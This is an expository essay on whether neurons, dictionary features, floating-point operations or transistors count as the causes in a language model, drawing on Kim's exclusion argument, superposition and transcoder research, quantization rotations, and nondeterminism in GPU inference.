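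We can read a feature back from an activation vector x by taking the dot product with the feature's direction d and applying ReLU, or ReLU(d·x). At (1, 0) the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. When the first two features are fully active, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right features at half their strength.

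A better formula would have recovered them. It subtracts the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplies the results by 2/3, which turns (1/2, 1/2, −1) into (1, 1, 0). This gives the correct coefficients whenever at least one of the three features is absent. So with two active features, the vector still contained the information that the ReLU readout failed to use. With three equally active features, no formula can recover the coefficients from the vector.

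### Why the features have to be rare

Suppose each feature is either absent or fully active, independently of the others. If each is active half the time, the ReLU readout is wrong half the time. If each is active one time in a hundred, the readout is wrong only when two or more coincide, about three times in ten thousand. Researchers call rarely active features sparse. Most text is not in French and doesn't mention a given person, so many features of language are plausibly sparse.

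Nonlinearity also helps separate features that share a neuron. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features push one neuron in opposite directions. If h is the neuron's value, reading the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) goes wrong only when both are active. The best linear formula accounts for just half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

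Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, finds an intermediate stage in which directions overlap but the network omits some features.

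The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but how many of them are usable for features depends on the readout. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most k features are active at once, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k², while methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the vector need only a number proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

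### Coefficients and readings

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is called overcomplete. With such a dictionary, infinitely many lists of coefficients give the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine which features are present. A sparse autoencoder picks one list by favouring those with few active features.

In this setting, "feature" can mean a coefficient posited to explain how the vector arose, as in the sum used by Elhage and colleagues, or a reading, which is the value an encoder computes from the vector. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for readings. Its encoder multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix and applies JumpReLU, which sets every result below a threshold to zero.

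For the three directions, the two come apart as follows.

| Coefficients | Activation vector | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1.2, 0.4, 0) | (1, 0.35) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The coefficients determine the vector, but many lists of coefficients give the vector (0, 0). The vector determines the readings, but the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.35) both give the readings (1, 0, 0). So if features are readings, they supervene on the neurons but the neurons don't supervene on them, and the exclusion argument makes the features idle, as it did with the French feature. If features are coefficients, the neurons supervene on the features, and the same argument makes the neurons idle.

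There is good reason to think the second result is wrong. In the toy model, the coefficients are the network's input, and a weight matrix turns them into the vector, so they determine it as an earlier cause determines a later effect. A realizer has to be present at the same time as what it realizes, so the coefficients aren't realizers. Once the layer has reached (0, 0), the output is the same whether the coefficients were all 1 or all 0. In a language model, the coefficients could be properties of the text, such as its being in French, and these too come before the activation vector and affect later layers only through it. If the coefficients were instead hidden facts about the layer itself, over and above its activations, then two layers with identical weights and activations could differ in a way that had no effect on anything afterwards, and there seems to be little reason to believe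 in such facts.

Sparsity complicates this because, if at least one of the three features is always absent, the better formula recovers the coefficients from the vector, and each list determines the other. The situation is then the same as with rotated bases, where the exclusion argument applies in both directions. The one-way dependence of the readings comes from the ReLU more than from the number of features. Without the ReLU, any two of the three dot products would be enough to locate the vector.

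### The simulated larger network

Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks we observe are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, each feature would have its own neuron and wouldn't interfere with the others. They consider defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular.

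The two neurons of the small layer could realize the three units of a larger one despite being fewer. A program can store a spreadsheet with a million cells in a few hundred memory slots by recording only the cells that aren't empty. The memory then fixes the content of every cell, but the cells can't all vary freely. Likewise, two neurons can fix the values of three units as long as no more than two of the units are active. The larger network's state (1, 1, 1) has no counterpart of its own in the smaller one.

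A simulation also has to get from one state to the next correctly. Suppose the larger network has a later unit that responds when its first and second units are both fully active. In the small network, the readings of the first two features add up to 1 whether one or both of them are active, so no threshold on that sum can distinguish the two cases. But a later neuron could instead take the dot product of the vector with the direction opposite to d3. The result is 1/2 when either feature is active alone and 1 when both are, so a threshold of 3/4 separates the cases. The neuron gives the wrong answer only when all three features are active. The small network can therefore simulate this step well by operating directly on the vector, without first computing the two readings that a researcher would use to describe what happened.

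Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that storing n sparse yes-or-no features takes a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of n, while computing them takes many more. A network with fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordering of n "both active" outputs needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(n log n). For n equal to a million, ignoring constant factors, storage takes about 20 dimensions and computation takes a width of about 4,500. The bound applies to one design that must handle a whole family of tasks, so a particular function may need less width. Still, a layer may be able to *hold* the states of a much larger network than it could compute.

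Researchers disagree about whether trained networks compute in superposition, and Shi and colleagues also review this dispute. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others (2026) then showed that the set-up had mixed the features slightly, which added a linear component to the task, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

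Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training penalized errors. With squared errors, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With fourth powers, which penalize a few large errors much more than many small ones, it handled them all. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. When the researchers transplanted one feature's pattern onto the neurons of another feature, the strongest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested. In this network, a pattern over several neurons fills the causal role that a single unit would have in the larger network, so it realizes that unit in the way a chemical realizes dormitivity. The match is only approximate, because the outputs were about four-fifths of their proper size. This result from one small network with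 an unusual loss shows that such computation is possible, but not that language models rely on it.

### What replacement models leave out

If a language model is simulating a larger network of features, a description of the model in terms of those features should be closed or nearly closed. Researchers have come close to testing this directly.

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues trained a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. They used it to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model and left the attention layers unchanged. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. They had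 excluded prompts on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the error was 21.7 per cent, with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error node" and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nothing in the feature description explains the error nodes, which, they write, "pop out of nowhere". So the description isn't closed, because at every layer it needs new information from the activations it was supposed to replace.

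They also estimated how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through these gaps, by tracing weighted paths between the two. They found that 61 per cent of the influence passed through features alone, and the other 39 per cent passed through at least one error node. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37 per cent passed through features alone. On one prompt, which requested malware using scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, and they couldn't identify what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

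Newer figures vary widely with the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same top token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test, because the probabilities can shift considerably without changing which token comes first, and the paper used only a narrow set of its own prompts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced both attention and MLP layers and explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each layer, so almost 40 per cent could be unexplained in some layers.

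In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided up a model's weights instead of its activations. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces, and found that about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces mattered for each token. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a comparable figure of 10 per cent for a sparse autoencoder that stood in for a single layer of GPT-4. When they searched long enough for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, they found some that wrecked the predictions.

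### Whether the residue decides the level

The neurons determine the output completely, while the features leave a residue. Whether this makes the neurons the lower level depends on what kind of error the residue is.

Rebuilding the three-direction layer's vector from its readings can produce two kinds of error. When the first two features are fully active, the readings are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and adding up the directions weighted by those readings gives only half of the actual vector. The readings still determine the vector, since two dot products are enough to locate a point in the plane, so this error comes from the method of rebuilding. When the vector is (1, 0.35), the readings are (1, 0, 0) and the rebuilt vector is (1, 0). No method could reliably recover the vector here, because (1, 0) gives the same readings. Only the second kind of error shows that the dependence is one-way. A real encoder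 sets nearly all of its millions of readings to zero, so it probably makes both kinds of error, but the published percentages don't separate them.

The percentages also depend on the dictionary, and larger dictionaries leave smaller errors. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and others (2025) needed a constant term to fit a curve to this improvement, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. That extrapolates beyond any dictionary yet trained, and Gao and others left the origin of the constant open. Engels and others (2025) found that a simple linear formula can predict part of the error from the activation vector, which suggests that some of what the dictionaries miss has a regular structure that a better method might capture. The present evidence therefore shows that these dictionaries are imperfect, but not that every possible description in terms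 of features would leave a gap.

If a dictionary had no error, its readings would determine the activation vector and the vector would determine the readings, so each could exclude the other, as with two rotated bases. The same is true of an imperfect dictionary if we count the error nodes as part of the description, because the readings and the errors together add up to the original activations. So the neurons exclude the features as a whole only if the list of features is incomplete. Comparing a single feature with all the neurons doesn't give the neurons priority, because one can equally compare a single neuron with all the features.

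Even a perfect score wouldn't quite establish closure. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder might make no errors on its training texts and still have learned a different function from the original, and the difference would show up on unusual inputs. Closure also has to hold when somebody changes the model's state. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small changes in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

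### Against treating all computation as operations on features

Some directions in a language model's activation space clearly represent properties of the text, and changing the activations along them changes the output as expected. People often add the much stronger hypothesis that everything a network computes is an operation on features, that each feature has its own direction, and that each stands for something a person could understand in isolation. If this is right, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

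Finding many features supports this less than it may seem to, since researchers look for computations that fit the picture and report the ones they find. Some known cases also fit badly. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days of the week and months of the year around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. And some variables may have a clear function without standing for anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at which inputs made the counter high would struggle to work out what it was for.

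It isn't clear that there is one correct catalogue of features, either. As a dictionary grows, it tends to split a general feature into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Such splitting could reflect fine distinctions in the network, but it doesn't have to. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case from Makelov and others (2025) in which the data contained exactly two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 random directions scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. The opposite error also occurs. In one dictionary, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a feature for that particular word activated in its place.

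This makes the exclusion argument hard to apply, because it requires a definite M to exclude. If one dictionary contains a single French feature and a larger one contains fifty features for French in different contexts, it isn't obvious which dictionary's features compete with the neurons as causes. We also can't simply choose the dictionary whose features are easiest to interpret. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, including tests of interpretability.

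Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders on different grounds. A transcoder computes its output with a different kind of formula from the network's own, so they find it hard to relate its features to "the actual objects that are doing the computations", which they take to be the parameters and nonlinearities. They also report that their own method doesn't split features, since it used about the same number of pieces however many they made available. The first point is a reasonable objection to transcoders as explanations, but neither point shows that features aren't causes. The weights are the same on every run, so by themselves they can't explain why the model continued one sentence in French and another in English. To explain that, we also need the state of the network, and we still have to decide how to describe it.

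The most general objection goes back to Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation*, which argues that a system can know how to do something without representing what it knows. Suppose a chess program contains an explicit model of the board. The model helps explain how the program chooses a legal move, but it can't fully explain it, because the program still has to choose a move on the model. If the program also represented the rules, something would have to apply that representation too. At some point a mechanism must just produce the right moves, and its workings need not divide into further features with meanings of their own.

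The same goes for the French feature. Some part of the network had to detect that the text was French, and the best description of that part may be a large number of weights and activations. In that case, the feature could still be a cause of the French word, since a cause doesn't need to belong to a complete set of causes. But a defender of features couldn't claim that they form a closed level, and so couldn't use the exclusion argument against the neurons.

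## Floating-point operations and transistors as realizers

Neurons, rotated directions and features are all quantities in a calculation. The two remaining candidates, floating-point operations and transistors, describe that calculation as it runs on chips. They look more like the lower level that the exclusion argument requires, because chips are physical, unlike directions in activation space.

### How a chip computes one activation

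To compute one hidden neuron's activation in an MLP layer of Oskin's 12-layer model, the chip has to add up 768 products for each token and apply the nonlinear function to the total.

In practice, the chip does this for many neurons together. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. The results of a matrix multiplication form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the program usually cuts this grid into tiles and gives each tile to one core. For example, a grid of 1,024 tokens and 1,024 neurons can be cut into 64 tiles of 128 by 128. One neuron's activation for one token is then one of 16,384 running totals that a core builds up side by side.

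The chip stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent, so the chip has to round most results. It may also change a number's format during the computation. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that converts activations to 4 bits. Before a matrix multiplication, the program divides all of a token's activations by a common scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 7, and rounds each to a whole number. The chip multiplies these by 4-bit weights, adds up the products as a 32-bit integer, converts the total to a 16-bit floating-point number and multiplies the scales back in. A single activation can therefore be a 32-bit integer, then a 16-bit floating-point number, then a 4-bit integer.

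While a core is adding, it keeps the running totals in registers or similar storage close to the arithmetic circuits, then reuses that storage for the next tile. It usually writes the finished activations to main memory, where the program for the next step reads them. But main memory is slow, so programmers often fuse several steps into one program that passes intermediate results along without writing them there. If they fuse the sum with the nonlinear function, the neuron's input never reaches main memory, and if they fuse more steps, neither does its activation.

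### Why no part of the chip is the neuron

An artificial neuron has no arithmetic circuit of its own on the chip, whereas a brain cell stays in place between one firing and the next. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, notes that to generate each token, the machine must stream the entire weight matrix through its arithmetic units. The weights of different neurons thus pass through the same units. Transistors that work on a neuron in the third layer may work on one in the ninth a moment later, and a different core may handle the first neuron when the next token comes. If a server is processing several users' texts together, the same neuron has several activations at about the same time, in different places.

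The weights are a partial exception, because they normally stay at the same memory addresses while the model is loaded. They make one neuron different from another, but they are the same on every run, so they can't be the state P.

This is a problem for Kim's way of sorting levels, on which a property and its realizer belong to the same object. The French reading belonged to the layer, and the layer's parts were its neurons. But no component of the chip is the layer, so the only physical object that could have both the reading and the voltages is the whole machine while it computes the layer.

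### What the realizer could be

An activation is stored as a pattern of bits in memory or in a register, but the bits don't determine the activation by themselves. Suppose a token's largest activation is 10.5, so that the scale in the 4-bit system is 1.5. Dividing an activation of 4 by this scale gives 2.67, which the chip rounds to 3. The program reads this 3 back as 4.5. For another token, with a scale of 0.5, the same bits would represent 1.5. A supervenience base for the activation therefore has to include the scale and the number format as well as the bits.

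The multiplications and additions that produced the number come before the activation, so they are better described as its causes than as its realizers. Even if we treat the activation as an event spread out in time, the *computing* of a 3, the next layer would respond in the same way to a 3 produced by different operations.

The remaining candidate is the physical process, a pattern of charges and voltages spread over registers, wires and memory cells. It covers the fused case, in which nothing reaches main memory. But it has no natural boundary, because the same core also holds totals for other neurons and perhaps for other people's texts. In a fused program, the chip may finish with one neuron's activation before it starts on another's, in which case it never holds the whole layer at once. Being at (3, 1) would then be a property of a short stretch of the process. This doesn't defeat the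 exclusion argument, because the French reading is spread over the same stretch, but it does make "the state of the network at a time" less precise than it seemed.

When the program stores the activations, the stored numbers, together with their scale and format, are the best candidate for the realizer. They determine the activations, exist at the same time as them, and are what the next step reads. When the program doesn't store the activations, the physical process is the only candidate left.

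### Rounding depends on the axes

*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that a 4-bit floating-point number can take: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The vector (3, 1) fits this format exactly. Rotating the layer so that the French direction lies along the first axis moves the vector to (2.6, −1.8). The format has neither number, so the chip rounds them and stores (3, −2). Rotating back gives (3.4, 1.2), and the French reading has changed from 2.6 to 3.

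Rotating the residual stream and its weights leaves the network's function unchanged in exact arithmetic, but with rounding, the original and rotated versions end up in different states. The chip rounds each stored coordinate separately, and rounding is nonlinear, so it singles out a basis for the same reason that ReLU does. The effect is tiny at ordinary precision, which is why the random rotations that Elhage and colleagues applied to their model hardly changed its loss, but it can be large at 4 bits.

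But rounding singles out whichever basis the programmer chose to store, which needn't consist of neurons or of the axes on which the model was trained. Rounding also doesn't create a one-way dependence between bases. It confines the layer's activations to a grid aligned with one basis, but the coordinates in either basis still determine the coordinates in the other.

### Rotating a model before rounding it

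Engineers use this freedom to make models smaller. Their main obstacle is the handful of extreme activations that Dettmers found. In the 4-bit integer format, the vector (14, 0.8) has a scale of 2, so its entries become 7 and 0.4, and the chip stores 7 and 0, losing the second activation. If we first change to the coordinates f1 and f2, at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, the vector becomes (10.47, 9.33). The scale is now about 1.5, and the chip stores 7 and 6. Converting back gives roughly (13.7, 1.1), so both activations are slightly wrong but neither is lost.

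The matrix that converts neurons to f1 and f2 is the smallest example of a Hadamard matrix. The entries of a Hadamard matrix all have the same size, so each old coordinate contributes equally to every new one. QuaRot applies large Hadamard matrices to the residual stream and folds them into the weights. Ashkboos and colleagues note that this doesn't affect the model's output, "assuming sufficient precision".

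They also rotate inside the MLP layers. After the nonlinear function has acted, while the activations are still in 16 bits, the chip applies a Hadamard rotation, rounds the results to 4 bits, and multiplies them by weights that include the reverse rotation. The inputs to this multiplication are therefore mixtures of neuron activations. The network still has neurons in the strict sense, since the nonlinear function acted on each one separately, but no entry in the 4-bit list is the activation of a single neuron.

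Some rotations work much better than others. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the best version scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on common-sense reasoning tasks. They then trained the rotation to minimize the rounded network's loss, leaving the original weights unchanged.

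The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after rounding to 4 bits. The two methods were tested on different sets of tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, no rotation | 4 bits, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRot | Llama-2 7B | 69.8 | – | 65.6 |
| QuaRot | Llama-2 70B | 77.1 | – | 76.0 |
| SpinQuant | Llama-2 7B | 66.9 | 36.8 | 64.0 |
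| SpinQuant | Llama-2 70B | 72.9 | 35.6 | 71.2 |
| SpinQuant | Llama-3 8B | 69.6 | 40.5 | 65.5 |

The unrotated scores come from GPTQ, a standard method that rounds weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. SpinQuant also uses GPTQ, so the difference comes mainly from the coordinates. The problem goes away at higher precision. When Ashkboos and colleagues rounded the rotated 7B model to 8 bits by the simplest method, it lost less than 0.2 points.

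The best coordinates depend on the number format. Newer chips support 4-bit floating-point formats in which a small block of numbers shares a scale. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and requires the scale to be a power of two, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and allows finer scale values. Across six models, Frumkin and colleagues found that rotating within blocks of 32 raised average accuracy by 1.17 points for MXFP4 and lowered it by 0.45 for NVFP4, but the best NVFP4 recipe they found still included a rotation for four of the six models. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) also reports that NVFP4 benefits from rotations that match its blocks of 16 when they are combined with the paper's own version of GPTQ. For MXFP4, it reports a very large gap between rotated and unrotated versions.

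Wider rotations are not always better. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) argues that they work poorly with MXFP4 because they spread large values across blocks that each have their own scale. Jokar, who surveyed 43 such methods, reports that rotating the whole vector can badly damage an MXFP4 model even where rotating within blocks helps, but does not explain the difference. Many leading models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use no rotation.

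The chip rounds the stored coordinates and not their rotations, but this doesn't show that neurons in particular are the real causes, since the best quantization recipes often store other coordinates. If rounding did make the stored coordinates the real causes, then converting a model from one 4-bit format to another, with a rotation chosen for the new format, would change which quantities are causes in the model. Someone who thinks causation follows the hardware could accept that.

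### When the order of addition changes the answer

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

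This helps explain why language models often produce different text from the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which they always choose the most probable next token and so should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab found that the programs language models use to generate text combine the results from a GPU's parallel cores in a fixed order. The differences therefore don't come from the cores finishing in a different order each time, as many people had thought. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

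What varies is the number of requests that the server handles at once. With a large batch, there are enough tiles to occupy every core, and each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum between several cores and add up their partial results, or switch to a different multiplication instruction. Either change can alter the order of the additions. In one test, the company multiplied a single row by a matrix and then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The results differed by up to 1,669. (The numbers in this test were large, with partial sums that can reach about a billion, so the relative error was small.)

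The company tested whether such errors affect the text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Presumably the two continuations were almost equally probable, so a tiny error could reverse their order. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and further differences follow.

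The company then replaced the programs for the three operations that involve long sums. The new versions add in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and describes a deterministic version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, that builds on this work.

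Rounding differences can affect training too. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates text and another updates the weights, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit.

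### How nearly closed the neuron level is

The exclusion argument relied on the premise that the exact activations at one layer are sufficient for the exact activations at the next. This is not strictly true on an ordinary server, where the next activations also depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Batch size isn't a fact about the model's neurons, and it can't be part of the rule connecting the layers, because it changes while the weights stay the same. The neuron-level description is therefore only approximately closed.

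For many effects the approximation is good enough. Miao distinguishes cases where one particular value of a variable fixes the value of another from cases where *every* value does. A particular list of activations fixes the choice of token, in whatever order the chip adds, when the most probable token is far ahead, but not when two tokens are nearly tied. So the neuron state can be sufficient for the choice of token on most occasions without being sufficient in general. Even when the chosen token is the same, the exact probabilities may differ slightly, so the neuron state may not fix them.

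This is a problem for anyone who argues that neurons exclude features. The French reading counted as insufficient for the exact next state because different vectors with an active French feature lead to different later states. The neuron activations are also insufficient by that standard, since changing the order of addition slightly changes the later state. If we require only approximate sufficiency, the neuron activations easily meet the standard, but a reliable French feature may meet it too, at least for a coarse effect such as most of the probability going to French words.

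A defender of neurons could reply that a single reading leaves out nearly everything about the layer, while the list of activations leaves out only the rounding. That is a fair reason to prefer the list for predicting exact values, but it is irrelevant to the exclusion principle, which applies to sufficient causes, because the list is only nearly sufficient.

Engineers can also close this gap by keeping the order of addition the same. The order then becomes part of the rule, like the weights, and the activations fix what follows. In the company's speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved deterministic version and 26 seconds without it. On the ordinary server, the activations aren't quite a sufficient cause of the next state, so under the exclusion argument they exclude nothing. Once an administrator installs the deterministic version, they are sufficient, and the argument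 implies that the French feature becomes idle, which is strange because the model works almost exactly as before.

Moving down to floating-point operations closes the gap without new software. If P includes every number the machine is holding, the batch and the program's position in its instructions, it fixes the next step, as the 1,000 identical multiplications suggest. P also fixes the activations, but not the reverse, because the activations leave out the partial sums and the other users' data. So floating-point operations meet the requirements for a lower level better than neurons do. But the argument that excluded the French reading now excludes the neurons too, so they become causally idle along with the features.

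### The case for stopping at physics

Even the floating-point description is closed only while the power stays on, the chip doesn't overheat, and no stray particle flips a bit in memory. If a particle does flip a bit, the earlier numbers and the program don't explain the next number. To explain it, we have to mention the particle, which isn't part of the floating-point description.

The same is true of transistors if we think of them as switches. A circuit treats a range of low voltages as 0 and a range of high ones as 1, and it works as designed only while electrical noise stays within those ranges. When a voltage drifts out of range, the description in terms of "on" and "off" has nothing useful to say about what follows. Physics does, because heat, noise and stray particles are all physical. On this view, every description above physics has exceptions that it can't account for in its own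 terms, while physics never needs help from outside. (If some physical processes are random, the physical state fixes only the chances of what follows, but nothing from outside physics changes those chances.)

Kim would most naturally stop at this level, since his argument assumes from the start that the physical domain is causally complete. Stopping here also makes the choice of basis unimportant. Neurons, rotated directions and dictionary features all depend on the physical state, which doesn't depend on them, so exclusion runs only one way.

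However, "physics is closed" is a claim about physics as a whole, and the exclusion argument requires a particular P. The chip's physical state at one moment doesn't fix its state at the next, because the chip draws current from a power supply, gives off heat to the room and can be hit by a particle from outside. A P that is sufficient without conditions has to include everything that could reach the chip in time to affect the result. Such a P is a supervenience base for the French reading, but only because adding unrelated facts to a base always gives another base. It is as much a state of the machine's surroundings as of the machine, which is hardly what anyone means by the realizer of a feature. If we limit P to the chip, we have to add the condition that nothing interferes, and the physical description then loses its special advantage over the floating-point description.

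### The case against

The other difficulty is that a model doesn't depend on any one kind of chip. Liu and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on a MacBook's CPU, both in 16 bits and with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and other people run it on GPUs. The patterns of voltage in these chips have little in common, so we couldn't use a law about the voltages in a MacBook to predict what a GPU will do. Even two GPUs or two versions of the same software may round differently, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. Yet a rule such as "if the French reading is above 2, this later unit responds" holds on all of them, apart from borderline cases.

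Kim could reply, as he did about jade and pain, that French-on-a-MacBook and French-on-a-GPU are different properties. But the weights, which play the role of the wiring, are the same on both, and everything that follows from the reading is the same up to rounding. The chips differ in speed, power consumption and the last digits of their sums.

A stronger reply for Kim is that the exclusion argument is about one run on one machine, so generality is irrelevant to it. The French feature may be more useful in explanations because other machines could have done the same thing, but it doesn't follow that the feature caused anything in this run, where these particular voltages were enough. This reply is consistent, and the facts about different chips can't refute it, but they do show how much we would have to give up to accept it. The statement that the model wrote "est" because the text was French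 would be false as a claim about causes. So would the statement that a wrong answer came from a rounding error, and an engineer's diagnosis that a machine crashed because a transistor was stuck.

Transistors consist of silicon and small amounts of other elements, which consist of electrons and nuclei, and Block's worry about causal powers draining away applies from there down. Someone who stops at transistors needs a reason that doesn't apply equally well to floating-point operations or neurons. Closure isn't such a reason, since all three levels are closed only while nothing interferes. Someone who goes all the way down to physics avoids that problem, but can no longer say that the French feature is idle because the neurons do the causing, since on that view the neurons are idle too.

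## Criteria for choosing one level as the cause

Only physics as a whole is causally closed, so if closure is the criterion, neither neurons nor features cause anything. Anyone who thinks something inside the network caused the French word needs a different criterion, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several.

### Difference-making and proportionality

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should be enough for the effect but no more specific than the effect requires. His example is a pigeon that pecks at red things. When it pecks at a crimson object, the object's being crimson is too specific to be the cause, and its being coloured isn't specific enough, since the pigeon ignores blue. In 2009 List and Menzies put a similar idea as two conditions. A property makes the difference to an effect if the effect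 would occur if the property were present, and would not occur if it were absent. One checks these conditions by considering the possible situations most like the actual one.

Suppose the two-neuron layer is at (3, 1) and a later readout fires when n1 + n2 exceeds 3. The sum is 4, so the readout fires. The layer's being at exactly (3, 1) meets the first condition but not the second, because the layer could easily have been at (2.9, 1.1) instead, where the sum is still 4 and the readout still fires. The sum's exceeding 3 meets both conditions. So the coarse property, rather than the exact state, made the difference, which reverses Kim's verdict.

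This selects a grain, or how finely to divide the layer's states, but not a basis. The sum exceeds 3 exactly when the rotated coordinate f1 exceeds about 2.12 or, in polar coordinates, when the distance multiplied by the sum of the angle's sine and cosine exceeds 3. All these formulas describe the same region of the plane. The formula in f1 is the simplest, but a different readout would make a neuron's formula the simplest.

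The test doesn't exclude single neurons either. If n2 stays at 1, the readout fires only when n1 exceeds 2, so n1 being above 2 also made the difference. If n2 can vary too, n1 being above 2 didn't make the difference, because the readout doesn't fire when n1 is 2.5 and n2 is 0.2. The answer depends on which alternatives we count as most like the actual situation.

Which level is the cause also depends on the effect. If the effect is the readout's firing, the exact state is too specific to be the cause. If the effect is the exact next state of a residual stream, the exact present state is about right, because the stream adds to its old vector, so almost any change now makes a change later. Kim could therefore insist that the effect is the exact next state, which would make the exact present state the cause. List and Menzies can accept this, since they allow that both levels sometimes make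 a difference. Besides the principle about sufficient causes, Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* states a principle on which a property and its base never both cause the same effect. That principle leaves open which of them is the cause, but by the difference-making criterion, the cause of the readout's firing is the sum.

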